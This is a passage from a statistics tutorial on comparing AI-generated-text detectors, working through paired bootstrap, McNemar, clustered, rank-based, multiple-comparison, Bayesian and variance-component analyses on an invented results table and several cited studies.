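| Human 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Human 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Human 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Human 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Human 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Machine 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Machine 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Machine 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Machine 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Machine 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The AUCs are 0.78 and 0.64. The standard error of their difference can be computed from the last column alone, because the variance of the differences already includes the covariance. This variance is 0.018 for the human texts and 0.008 for the machine texts, so the standard error is √(0.018/5 + 0.008/5) = 0.072 and z is 1.9. Both detectors do poorly on the same texts, so treating their AUCs as independent would inflate the standard error to 0.25. Ten texts are far too few for a good normal approximation, so the resulting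 p-value is not worth reporting.

Here are the results for four cells of the invented comparison, assuming a correlation of 0.6 in each:

| Cell | A minus B | Standard error | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, news | +0.004 | 0.0051 | 0.43 | −0.006 to 0.014 |
| G2, news | +0.012 | 0.0060 | 0.046 | 0.000 to 0.024 |
| G3, essays | −0.010 | 0.0083 | 0.23 | −0.026 to 0.006 |
| G4, reviews | +0.090 | 0.0131 | below 0.0001 | 0.064 to 0.116 |

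A is almost certainly better than B on G4's reviews. Its lead on G2's news is barely significant, and the true difference could be close to zero. On G1's news, the whole interval lies within 0.02 of zero. If the evaluator decided before the test that differences under 0.02 don't matter, this is good evidence that the detectors are about equally good there. The results don't support the same conclusion for G3's essays, because B could be ahead by as much as 0.026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind, with the limits fixed in advance.

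An evaluator can also work out beforehand how many texts a test needs. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting a difference of 0.02 with that probability requires a standard error of about 0.007. With AUCs near 0.90 and a correlation of 0.6, that takes about 880 texts per class, more than the 500 in the invented comparison.

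Miller gives a similar formula for average scores, with an example that needs 969 questions. About 730 would be enough, because a paired comparison of two models with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 should have half the variance of an unpaired one, and the example uses two thirds.

### Bootstrap and permutation tests

DeLong's test works only for the AUC. F1 is not an average of per-text scores, because the effect of one more false positive depends on the number of true positives. Resampling the texts makes it possible to compare F1 scores without a formula for the standard error. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), which compares medical prediction models, uses DeLong's test for AUC and a paired bootstrap for F1 and recall.

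The paired bootstrap for one cell works like this:

1. Draw 500 human and 500 machine texts from the test set at random, with replacement. Some texts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate F1 for both detectors on these same 1,000 texts, and subtract B's from A's.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 differences. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.
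5. Count the differences at or below zero, and those at or above zero. If k is the smaller count, p = 2(k + 1)/10,001.

If 170 of the differences are at or below zero, p is 0.034. Using the same drawn texts for both detectors is essential, because separate draws would ignore the pairing and make the interval too wide.

Yuan and colleagues calculated their p-values slightly differently, by centring the bootstrap differences on zero to represent the null hypothesis. The p-value is then the share of centred differences that are at least as far from zero as the measured difference. The two methods usually agree closely.

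A threshold chosen on validation texts should stay fixed across rounds, but one chosen on the test texts has to be chosen again in each round.

A permutation test instead asks what differences would arise if it made no difference which detector produced which verdict:

1. For each text, toss a coin. On heads, swap A's verdict with B's. On tails, leave them as they are.
2. Calculate F1 for the two shuffled sets of verdicts, and subtract.
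3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. If k of the shuffled differences are at least as far from zero as the real one, p = (k + 1)/10,001.

Testing the AUC this way requires first replacing each detector's scores with their ranks among the 1,000 texts, because swapping raw scores would mix two scales.

The permutation test doesn't rely on a normal distribution, so it suits small test sets. But its null hypothesis is stricter than equal F1, because it assumes that the two detectors are interchangeable on every text. Two detectors can reach the same F1 with very different mixes of errors, and the p-value is then only approximate. The test also doesn't give a confidence interval without further work. The bootstrap is more useful for most comparisons.

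Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for plain averages such as accuracy, where the ordinary standard error is enough. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to F1 or to the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

### McNemar's test for verdicts

When each text simply gets a right or wrong verdict, an older and simpler test is available. Quinn McNemar, a psychologist, published it in 1947. Suppose A and B give these verdicts on 1,000 texts:

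| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 850 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 50 |

A is right on 91% of the texts and B on 89%. The 900 texts on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to tell the detectors apart, so the test uses only the other 100. If the detectors were equally accurate, each of these discordant texts would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The statistic is

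χ² = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4

The chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.046. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in 100 coin tosses is about 0.057. The two p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, although the evidence is the same. A sensible report would give the exact value and describe A's lead as probable but uncertain. An evaluator who runs both versions and reports only the smaller p-value slightly overstates the evidence.

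Accuracy combines two kinds of error, and testing only the total can hide a serious problem. Suppose the discordant texts divide like this:

| | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 55 | 10 |
| Human texts | 5 | 30 |

A is more accurate overall, but it falsely flags 25 more human texts than B. McNemar's test on the human texts alone gives a p-value of about 0.00002 in B's favour. For a school worried about false accusations, B is the better detector at these thresholds. Evaluators should therefore run McNemar's test separately on the human texts, to compare false positive rates, and on the machine texts, to compare true positive rates.

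### Texts that share a prompt, source or author

In their basic form, all these tests assume that the texts are independent, but often they are not. If a test includes three rewrites of the same article, a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the others. Texts that share a prompt, a source document or an author form a cluster, and the evaluator should treat them as providing less information than the same number of independent texts.

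Karr and colleagues had four versions of each of their 642 abstracts, the original and three rewrites, so they resampled whole papers 2,000 times instead of individual texts. In the 2023 to 2025 group, with 336 papers and 1,008 rewrites, Pangram missed 13.5% of the rewrites, with a 95% interval from 11.0% to 16.0%. The usual formula, which treats the rewrites as independent, would have given 11.4% to 15.6%. The interval from resampling papers is about a fifth wider, so the 1,008 rewrites give about as much precision as 720 independent ones.

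The study's main conclusions hold despite the clustering. GPTZero missed 38.4% of the same rewrites, and its interval, 34.7% to 41.9%, is far above Pangram's.

The effect can be much larger. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests of language models:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
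| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

DROP has many questions about each passage of text. Its clustered standard error is three times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. MGSM has the same 250 questions in ten languages.

For average scores, Miller gives a formula that combines pairing and clustering. If d is the difference between the two detectors on one text (for accuracy, 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise), and d̄ is its average over all n texts, then

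SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_clusters ( Σ_texts in cluster (d − d̄) )² ]

The inner sum adds the differences within a cluster before squaring. If these differences tend to favour the same detector, they reinforce each other and the standard error grows. If they favour A and B at random, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Suppose the 100 discordant texts in the McNemar example come in pairs that share a prompt, and both texts in a pair always favour the same detector. There are then only 50 independent results, split 30 to 20, and the p-value from the chi-squared version of the test rises from 0.046 to 0.16.

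What matters for a comparison is whether the differences are clustered, not whether the scores are. If one prompt produces texts that both detectors find equally hard, it affects both of their error rates but not the difference between them. Clustering can therefore widen the interval for each detector a lot and the interval for their difference only a little. There is no guarantee of this, so the evaluator should check it by resampling whole clusters:

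1. Put every text into a cluster with all the texts that share its source. A human article and the machine texts generated from its title belong together.
2. Draw as many clusters as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement. Each time a cluster is drawn, include all of its texts.
3. Calculate both detectors' AUC or F1 on the resulting texts, and subtract.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and find the interval and p-value as in the ordinary bootstrap.

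If one author wrote several of the source articles, the author should be the cluster, because it contains the smaller groups. A permutation test needs the same change, with one coin toss for each cluster instead of each text. Neither method works well with only a handful of clusters, so a test set of 500 essays by eight students can't support a precise comparison, however it is analysed. (Generators and domains are clusters too, but they matter for claims about several cells, which come later.)

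A language model may give different verdicts when asked about the same text more than once. Averaging them gives a steadier verdict, but the average still counts as only one result. In an example by Miller in which the difficulty of questions varies evenly from very easy to very hard, averaging two answers to each question reduces the variance of a model's mean score by a third. Four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more texts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles both paired comparisons and clusters of repeated answers.

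Errors of this sort seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the reported standard errors in typical tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error in the example with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88 were too small by that much, the correct p-value would be between 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.035.

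### Large samples, perfect scores and retraining

With enough texts, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If two detectors had true AUCs of 0.902 and 0.900 and a correlation of 0.6, about 39,000 texts per class would typically be enough to reach p = 0.05, though no editor would notice the difference. Yuan and colleagues found that their 15 models were, on average, 0.85 percentage points less accurate on their own texts than on those of all the other models. They rightly called this difference small, even though the p-value was below 0.0001.

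The size of difference that matters depends on the use. *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide from the maker of the medical statistics program MedCalc, suggests that an AUC difference of 0.03 may be negligible in most clinical settings and that a difference of 0.10 is generally important. These are poor rules for detectors, because many have AUCs close to 1, where even a small difference can matter.

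DeLong's test, like the methods for a single AUC, becomes unreliable when AUCs are near 1. If one detector has an AUC of exactly 1, the test assigns no error to that AUC, and if both do, the z statistic is 0/0, which is undefined. When the AUCs are slightly below 1, the result depends on a few badly ranked texts, and the normal approximation is poor.

Bootstrapping can't measure the uncertainty in a false positive rate when a detector makes no false positives. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the bootstrap interval that Karr and colleagues report for each false positive rate runs from 0% to 0%. Each true rate could still be about 1%. If a larger or harder test set isn't available, the evaluator can list the misranked texts and report that the test can't separate the detectors.

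The last limit is that DeLong's test treats both models as trained and fixed, and accounts only for the choice of test texts, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out. The test therefore suits someone choosing between two finished products, but not a researcher who claims that one training method is better than another, because training the same detectors again would give different AUCs.

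Suppose each detector's AUC varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, independently of the other's. For the AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88, adding this variation raises the standard error of the difference from 0.0095 to 0.017, and the p-value from 0.035 to 0.24. The evidence that this trained A beats this trained B is unchanged, but the evidence that A's method is better than B's is weak. Training each method several times and reporting the spread would strengthen it.

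Retrained models can't simply be added to DeLong's test as extra data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, built pairs of models with the same expected performance by adding equal amounts of noise to two copies of a dataset. A valid test should find a significant difference in at most 5% of such pairs. DeLong's test found one in 21% of cases when they applied it to scores from ten-fold cross-validation, and in 77% when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times. The repetitions added scores but no new data, and the test treated the scores as independent.

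## Testing a difference over all pairs

Over the twelve generator-domain pairs, A's mean AUC is 0.022 higher than B's. A test on the texts of one pair can show whether A's lead on that pair would hold for a new sample of texts. To find out whether A tends to do better on other pairs too, the evaluator needs a test in which the pairs are the sample.

Such a test takes one difference from each pair, whether the pair has 500 texts or 50,000. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), a widely followed guide for machine learning, points out that the sample size is then the number of datasets, which is often well below 30. Here each pair counts as a dataset, so the sample size is twelve.

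The usual tests also assume that the differences are independent. These twelve are not, because pairs share generators and domains, but we treat them as independent for now to make the tests easier to follow. The p-values given below for the whole table are therefore provisional.

### Three tests on the invented table

The table lists the differences from the smallest to the largest, ignoring their signs.

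| Pair | A minus B | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| G3, reviews | +0.003 | 1 |
| G1, news | +0.004 | 2 |
| G3, news | −0.005 | 3 |
| G1, reviews | +0.006 | 4 |
| G2, reviews | +0.008 | 5 |
| G1, essays | +0.009 | 6 |
| G3, essays | −0.010 | 7 |
| G2, news | +0.012 | 8 |
| G2, essays | +0.015 | 9 |
| G4, news | +0.060 | 10 |
| G4, essays | +0.075 | 11 |
| G4, reviews | +0.090 | 12 |

The sign test uses only the number of wins. If the detectors were equally good, each pair would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 10 heads in 12 tosses is 79/4,096, and doubling it to allow for a lead in either direction gives p = 0.039. Nine wins would have given p = 0.15. The test assumes nothing about the size of the differences, but it has little power because one detector has to win on almost every pair.

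The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the order of the sizes:

1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. Tied differences get their average rank.
2. Add up the ranks of the pairs that B wins: 3 + 7 = 10.
3. Add up the ranks of the pairs that A wins, which gives 68.
4. Take the smaller sum, 10. If every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, 43 of the 4,096 possible combinations of signs would give B a sum of 10 or less. Doubling this gives p = 86/4,096 = 0.021.

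The result is stronger than the sign test's because A's largest leads are much larger than B's. However, the test assumes that the differences are symmetric around their median, and these run from −0.010 to +0.090. It also needs unrounded results, since rounding creates ties.

The paired t-test compares the mean difference with its standard error:

t = mean difference / (SD / √n) = 0.0223 / (0.0331/√12) = 2.33

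With 11 degrees of freedom, p is 0.040, and the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from 0.001 to 0.043. This test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for this not to matter. Demšar puts that number at about 30 and notes that normality tests rarely detect a problem in smaller samples.

Larger leads for A can weaken its case in the t-test, because they can increase the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean. If A's three leads on G4 were three times as large, t would fall to 2.04 and p would rise to 0.07. If they were a third as large, t would be 2.91 and p would be 0.014. The other two tests would give the same p-values as before in both cases.

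The t-test and Wilcoxon results also depend on the scale. If we compare log-odds instead of AUCs, A's advantage on G4 is less extreme, and both tests give p = 0.009. The sign test result stays the same. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test for most comparisons of two classifiers, but for a table as lopsided as this one, it makes sense to report the sign test as well.

A common mistake is to run an unpaired t-test on the two columns of AUCs. The evaluator would then miss most of the evidence in the table, because the test's standard error of 0.025 includes the variation in difficulty from pair to pair. With that standard error, the same difference of 0.022 gives a p-value of about 0.4.

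### When the mean and the number of wins disagree

The three tests ask slightly different questions, and real results can make the answers diverge. In the table of 15 general-purpose models by Yuan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher F1 than GPT-5.5 on every generator except Gemini itself. These are the p-values calculated from the published F1 scores:

| Test | A and B, 12 pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, 15 generators |
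|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| Wilcoxon | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Paired t-test | 0.040 | 0.44 |

Gemini clearly wins more often, but because of its large loss on its own texts, there is little evidence that its mean is higher. (The generators share their human texts, so these p-values are provisional too.)

Gemini wins on seven of the eight generators from 2026, and the median difference is 0.4 points in its favour, but GPT-5.5 has the higher mean. In the invented table, A has the higher mean and more wins, while B has the higher median AUC.

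An evaluator should choose between these summaries before looking at the results. The mean suits a user for whom each additional error does about the same harm, because one bad failure can outweigh many small gains in the mean. The number of wins suits a user who wants the detector more likely to do better on a new pair, by any margin. The exception also matters here, because a user who expects a lot of text from Gemini should prefer GPT-5.5 regardless of the averages.

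### Three or more detectors

For larger comparisons, Demšar recommends starting with the Friedman test, which asks whether there are any differences among the detectors at all. The evaluator ranks the detectors on each pair, with 1 for the best, and averages each detector's ranks. With k detectors, N pairs and mean ranks R₁, …, R_k,

χ² = [12N / (k(k+1))] × [Σ R² − k(k+1)²/4]

Suppose three more invented detectors, C, D and E, join A and B on the same twelve pairs, with these mean ranks:

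| A | C | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 4.25 |

The squares of the ranks add up to 49, so χ² = 4.8 × (49 − 45) = 19.2. With four degrees of freedom, p is about 0.0007. Demšar prefers a less conservative version,

F = (N−1)χ² / (N(k−1) − χ²)

which is 7.3 here and leads to the same conclusion. The detectors differ, but neither version tells us which ones.

The next step in Demšar's procedure is the Nemenyi test. Two detectors differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

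CD = q √[k(k+1) / 6N]

For five detectors at the 0.05 level, q is 2.728, which allows for the ten possible comparisons. With twelve pairs, CD = 2.728 × √(30/72) = 1.76. A is therefore significantly better than D and E, by 2.00 and 2.50 ranks. C is better than E by 1.75 ranks, which is just too small to be significant. Papers often draw the mean ranks on a line and connect the detectors that are less than one critical difference apart.

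Mistakes in this procedure are easy to miss. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) reports that a faulty implementation of the Nemenyi test distorted the published ranking in a benchmark of programs that predict software faults. A reader spotted the error because one method ranked below another despite having a higher AUC on all three products in a dataset. Comparing the ranking with the raw results takes a few minutes and can catch this kind of error.

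### How the other detectors change the result

When all five detectors are ranked, A's mean rank is only 1.00 better than B's, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between the two. If only A and B were compared, their mean ranks would be 1.17 and 1.83 and the critical difference would be 0.57, so the same test would find A significantly better. Correcting for ten comparisons instead of one explains only part of this change, because the p-value among the five would be 0.12 even without the correction.

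Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to this dependence on the other competitors. In one example, two algorithms each win on ten of twenty datasets, by equal margins. Comparing only those two gives p = 1. When three more algorithms are added, the original two have mean ranks of 2 and 3.5, and the test finds a significant difference between them.

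The other algorithms in the pool can also hide a real difference between two algorithms. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test detected such a difference 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time when the pool also contained three much better algorithms.

Detector papers could easily run into this problem, because they often test several versions of a new detector. Suppose C, D and E were weaker versions of A that ranked between A and B wherever A wins, and below both wherever B wins. A would then lead B by 3.17 ranks, and the Nemenyi test would find a clear difference, even though A's and B's results had not changed.

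Benavoli and colleagues recommend a Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair of algorithms, with a correction for the number of comparisons. On 54 real datasets, the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0002 for two of their classifiers, regardless of which other classifiers were in the pool. With the mean-rank test, the same difference was significant in only seven of ten pools of four classifiers. Their recommendation is good for detectors, and the Friedman test can still serve as a first check.

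### Correcting for several tests

At the 0.05 level, twelve independent tests on equally good detectors have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant difference. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false claim at 5% or below, and it works even when the tests depend on each other:

1. Sort the p-values from the smallest to the largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests.
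3. Compare the next with 0.05 divided by the number of tests minus one, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. It and all the larger ones are not significant.

These are the five smallest p-values when we test each cell of the invented table separately, again assuming a correlation of 0.6 between the two AUC estimates:

| Pair | p | Holm's limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
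| G4, reviews | below 0.0001 | 0.05/12 = 0.0042 | yes |
| G4, essays | below 0.0001 | 0.05/11 = 0.0045 | yes |
| G4, news | below 0.0001 | 0.05/10 = 0.0050 | yes |
| G2, essays | 0.032 | 0.05/9 = 0.0056 | no |
| G2, news | 0.046 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | no |

Five cells are significant on their own, but only G4's three remain so after the correction. The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.0042 and gives the same result here. It never yields more significant results than Holm's method, and sometimes yields fewer. In one of Demšar's examples, three comparisons have p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Holm's limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so two results are significant, but only one is significant under Bonferroni's limit of 0.017.

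A study should run only the comparisons its question requires. Testing whether a new detector beats four existing ones takes four comparisons, not all ten possible among the five detectors. For studies that compare every pair, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful corrections.

Holm's correction changes some results in recent work on detectors. Yuan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.29 percentage points more accurate on its own texts than on those of the 14 other models. The 95% interval, 0.06 to 0.49, excludes zero, but the p-value after correction for 15 tests is 0.063. The same happened with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. *Who Writes What* (2025) uses Holm's method to compare groups of texts, and reports that the results of five detectors differed significantly between writing in the humanities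 and in science and technology. Neither study uses the correction to compare one detector with another.

### Counting the pairs with an established win

Many papers report the number of datasets on which a method is significantly better. This count can be misleading. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) simulated comparisons of two equally good methods on 100 independent datasets. Counting the datasets with p below 0.05 gave at least one false win in 96% of the simulations.

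Their alternative produces a number of wins that is too high at most 5% of the time. It uses one-sided p-values, which are small only when A is better. For N pairs, with p₍ᵤ₎ as the u-th smallest p-value, calculate

(N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

for u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop when the result exceeds 0.05. The last u before that is the number of established wins. In the invented table, the first three results are close to zero, but the fourth is 9 × 0.016 = 0.14. The evaluator can therefore claim that A is better on at least three of the twelve pairs.

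If the tests are independent, a method based on Fisher's way of combining p-values can establish more wins. It compares

−2 Σ ln p₍ᵢ₎, summed from i = u to N,

with a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. For u = 4 this gives p = 0.016 and for u = 5 it gives 0.07, so A would have four established wins. But the cells share human texts, so the first method is the right one here. When Dror and colleagues made some of their simulated datasets depend on each other, Fisher's method claimed too many wins in 23% of simulations and the first method in 5%.

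One of their real examples is much like a table of detector results. Two methods for classifying the sentiment of product reviews were each trained on one of four kinds of product and tested on another, giving twelve combinations. The newer method had p-values below 0.05 on ten of them, but Dror and colleagues could establish that it was better on only six.

The direction of each difference also needs checking. Another of their examples lists six languages on which one part-of-speech tagger is supposed to beat another, but its accuracy is lower on three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values were probably two-sided, so they were small for losses as well as wins.

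### Better on average or better on every pair

"A is better than B" can mean that A has a higher mean score over pairs of this kind, or that A is better on every such pair. The second claim is much stronger, and the evidence for the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a detector's AUC is 0.010 below A's in all twelve cells. The sign test gives p = 0.0005, which is strong evidence that A is generally better. But on G4's reviews, the difference of 0.010 has a standard error of about 0.012, so that cell alone shows very little. Demšar makes the same point with an extreme case in which one algorithm beats another on 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly. A count of significant wins would be zero, even though nobody would attribute all 1,000 wins to luck.

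The claim that A is better on every pair tested requires each one-sided p-value to be below 0.05. No correction for multiple testing is needed, because the claim is rejected if any one test fails. In the invented table, A trails on two pairs, so the results don't support this claim, but they do support the narrower claim that A is better on all three domains of G4.

A detector with a lower average score can still be the better one in a particular domain. *FIBER* (2026) introduces a detector of the same name, which combines Fast-DetectGPT with evidence from other detectors. FIBER's F1 ranges from 0.549 to 0.747 over four domains. The zero-shot detector Rank averages only 0.384, but it reaches 0.790 on scientific abstracts, higher than FIBER in any domain. FIBER is the better choice for mixed texts, but not necessarily for scientific abstracts alone.

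### Differences too small to matter

Some studies still treat a large p-value as evidence that two detectors are equally good. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) compared four classifiers on one dataset with paired t-tests over ten cross-validation folds. The best classifier, a support vector machine, scored 0.0015 higher in F1 than XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Because p was 0.098, the study concluded that the two were statistically equivalent.

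The p-value can't support this conclusion. It is also probably too small, because the folds share most of their training data. A standard correction for this overlap multiplies the standard error by about 1.45, which raises p to about 0.24. The corrected 95% interval for the difference in F1 runs from −0.001 to 0.004, so the two classifiers are equivalent on this kind of data if differences below 0.01 don't matter. This result doesn't extend to other pairs, since the folds all come from the same dataset.

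Bayesian methods can directly estimate the probability that a difference is too small to matter. In *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), the analyst chooses a range of practical equivalence, such as differences in accuracy of up to 0.01 in either direction. The analysis then gives the probabilities that the first classifier is better by more than this, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

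These probabilities can contradict the usual reading of a p-value. On 54 datasets, a decision tree and a slightly modified version differed significantly (p < 0.001), but the probability that they were practically equivalent rounded to 1.000. A comparison of two other classifiers gave p = 0.067, which most papers would report as no significant difference, but the probability that one of them was better by more than 0.01 was 0.966.

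The simplest version is a Bayesian sign test, which needs only three counts. With a range of ±0.01, A is better by more than 0.01 on five of the twelve invented pairs, B on none, and the other seven differences are inside the range. The evaluator then does the following:

1. Add a small prior weight of half a pair to the middle group, which gives weights of 5, 7.5 and 0.
2. Draw many possible sets of shares from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights. Each draw is a guess at how all pairs of this kind would divide among the three groups.
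3. Count how often each group makes up more than half.

A's group does so in about 23% of draws, and the middle group does in the other 77%. So although A is significantly better by all three ordinary tests, its advantage on most pairs is probably too small to matter.

This conclusion depends heavily on the range. With a range of ±0.005 instead, A is better on eight pairs and B on one, and three differences are too small to matter. The probability that A is practically better on most pairs rises from 0.23 to 0.85. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that no range is uniquely correct and leaves the choice to the analyst's experience. An evaluator should therefore fix the range before seeing the results and also report the results for at least one other range.

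A fixed range in AUC is also a crude choice for detectors, because the same difference matters more when the AUC is close to 1. A school could instead define the range by the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and treat two detectors as equivalent if the numbers they catch differ by fewer than, say, two in every hundred AI-written essays.

*Time for a Change* argues that machine learning should abandon significance tests. Comparing detectors doesn't require going that far, as long as the evaluator reports confidence intervals along with the p-values. But the Bayesian result is easier to use for choosing a detector, because it estimates how likely each choice is to make a meaningful difference.

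## When pairs share generators, domains and training data

The tests on the twelve pairs put A ahead of B with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, but they treated the pairs as independent. Three of the pairs share G4, and A's lead is large on all three. If A happens to be good at detecting some pattern in G4's text, that one strength raises its lead on G4's news, essays and reviews.

The simplest remedy is to average each generator's three differences and test the four averages. In thousandths of AUC, they are:

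| Generator | Mean of A minus B |
|---|---|
| G1 | +6.3 |
| G2 | +11.7 |
| G3 | −4.0 |
| G4 | +75.0 |

Their mean is still 22.3, or 0.022 in AUC, and their standard deviation is 35.8. The t-test gives

t = 22.3 / (35.8/√4) = 1.24

With three degrees of freedom, p is about 0.30, and the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.035 to 0.079. The AUCs are the same as before, but there is now almost no evidence that A would do better on new generators.

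A test that doesn't assume a normal distribution leads to the same conclusion. If the detectors were equally good, each generator's average would be as likely to favour B as A, so the evaluator can flip the four signs in all 16 possible ways and count how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. This happens in four of the 16 combinations (all plus, the observed signs, and their mirror images), so p = 0.25. With four generators, the p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125, even if A wins by a wide margin on every one. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six generators.

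Without G4, A's mean lead is 0.005, and a t-test on the other three generators gives p = 0.42.

Grouping the pairs by domain instead would be a serious mistake here. A's mean lead is 0.018 on news, 0.022 on essays and 0.027 on reviews, and a t-test on these three numbers gives p = 0.013. The means look consistent only because each includes the same large lead on G4.

### Splitting the variance

Averaging by generator works well when one kind of grouping matters much more than the other. A model with separate effects for generators and domains covers the general case and helps with planning. For generator i and domain j, write the difference between the detectors as

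dᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the mean difference over all generators and domains of this kind, aᵢ is the extra lead that A has on generator i in every domain, and bⱼ is its extra lead in domain j on every generator. The remainder eᵢⱼ includes any effect specific to that pair and the sampling error from its texts.

The variances of the three effects are called variance components, and calculating them takes a few lines of arithmetic. Numbers are in thousandths of AUC, except variances, which are in squared thousandths.

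1. From each cell, subtract its generator's mean and its domain's mean, and add back the overall mean. For G4's reviews, the remainder is 90 − 75 − 26.75 + 22.25 = 10.5.
2. Square the twelve remainders, add them up to get 411, and divide by (4 − 1)(3 − 1) = 6. The remainder's variance is 68.6.
3. The variance of the four generator means is 1,279. Each mean still contains a third of the remainder's variance, so subtract 22.9. The generator variance is 1,256.
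4. The variance of the three domain means is 20.3. Subtracting a quarter of the remainder's variance leaves a domain variance of 3.1.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation in AUC | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 1,256 | 0.035 | 95% |
| Domain | 3.1 | 0.002 | less than 1% |
| Remainder | 68.6 | 0.008 | 5% |

The remaining variation is about what sampling error alone would produce with 500 texts per class, so there is no sign that detector A is especially suited to particular combinations of generator and domain.

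The generator effect could reflect random variation between training runs as well as the generator's writing, because each row of the table depends on one training run of A and one of B. If each detector's AUC varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, as in the earlier example, the difference in a row would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. That could easily explain A's leads on G1 and G2, but not a lead of 0.075 on G4. Repeating the runs with several seeds would separate this variation from the effect of the generator.

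### How many generators and domains to test

In a complete table with g generators and d domains, the mean difference contains the average of g generator effects, d domain effects and gd remainders. If these are independent,

SE = √(σ²_G/g + σ²_D/d + σ²_E/gd)

For the invented table, the three terms are 314, 1.0 and 5.7, so the standard error is √321 = 17.9, or 0.018 in AUC. The t-test that treated all twelve pairs as independent used a standard error of 0.0096, a little over half as large.

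The same formula predicts the standard error of a larger comparison.

| Generators | Domains | Cells | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.011 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0.008 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.006 |

Testing A and B in 27 more domains would take ten times as many cells but barely reduce the standard error. Even unlimited texts in every cell would leave it at 0.018 after rounding. An 80% chance of detecting a true mean difference of 0.022 requires a standard error of about 0.008, which takes around 20 generators.

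Twelve generators in a single domain would give a smaller standard error than the present table, with the same number of cells. But I would not recommend that design, because the domain variance estimate comes from only three domains, and a detector's failure on a fourth would go unnoticed.

The generator variance is uncertain too. If the generator means follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.020 to 0.133. Leaving out G4 would lower the estimated generator effect from 0.035 to 0.007. The planning table therefore depends on how common generators like G4 are, and four generators are too few to estimate that.

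Other pairs of detectors can behave differently. The AUCs from Ebrahimi and colleagues for RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT, given near the start, also form a small complete table, with three generators and three domains. Here the remainder accounts for more than 99% of the estimated variance, mostly because RADAR fails on biomedical text by Claude 3. The domain estimate is slightly negative, so it counts as zero. In such a comparison, adding domains is as useful as adding generators, because each new cell adds nearly independent information. A small pilot study with a few of each is worth running before deciding which to add, even though its variance estimates will be rough.

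### Mixed-effects regression

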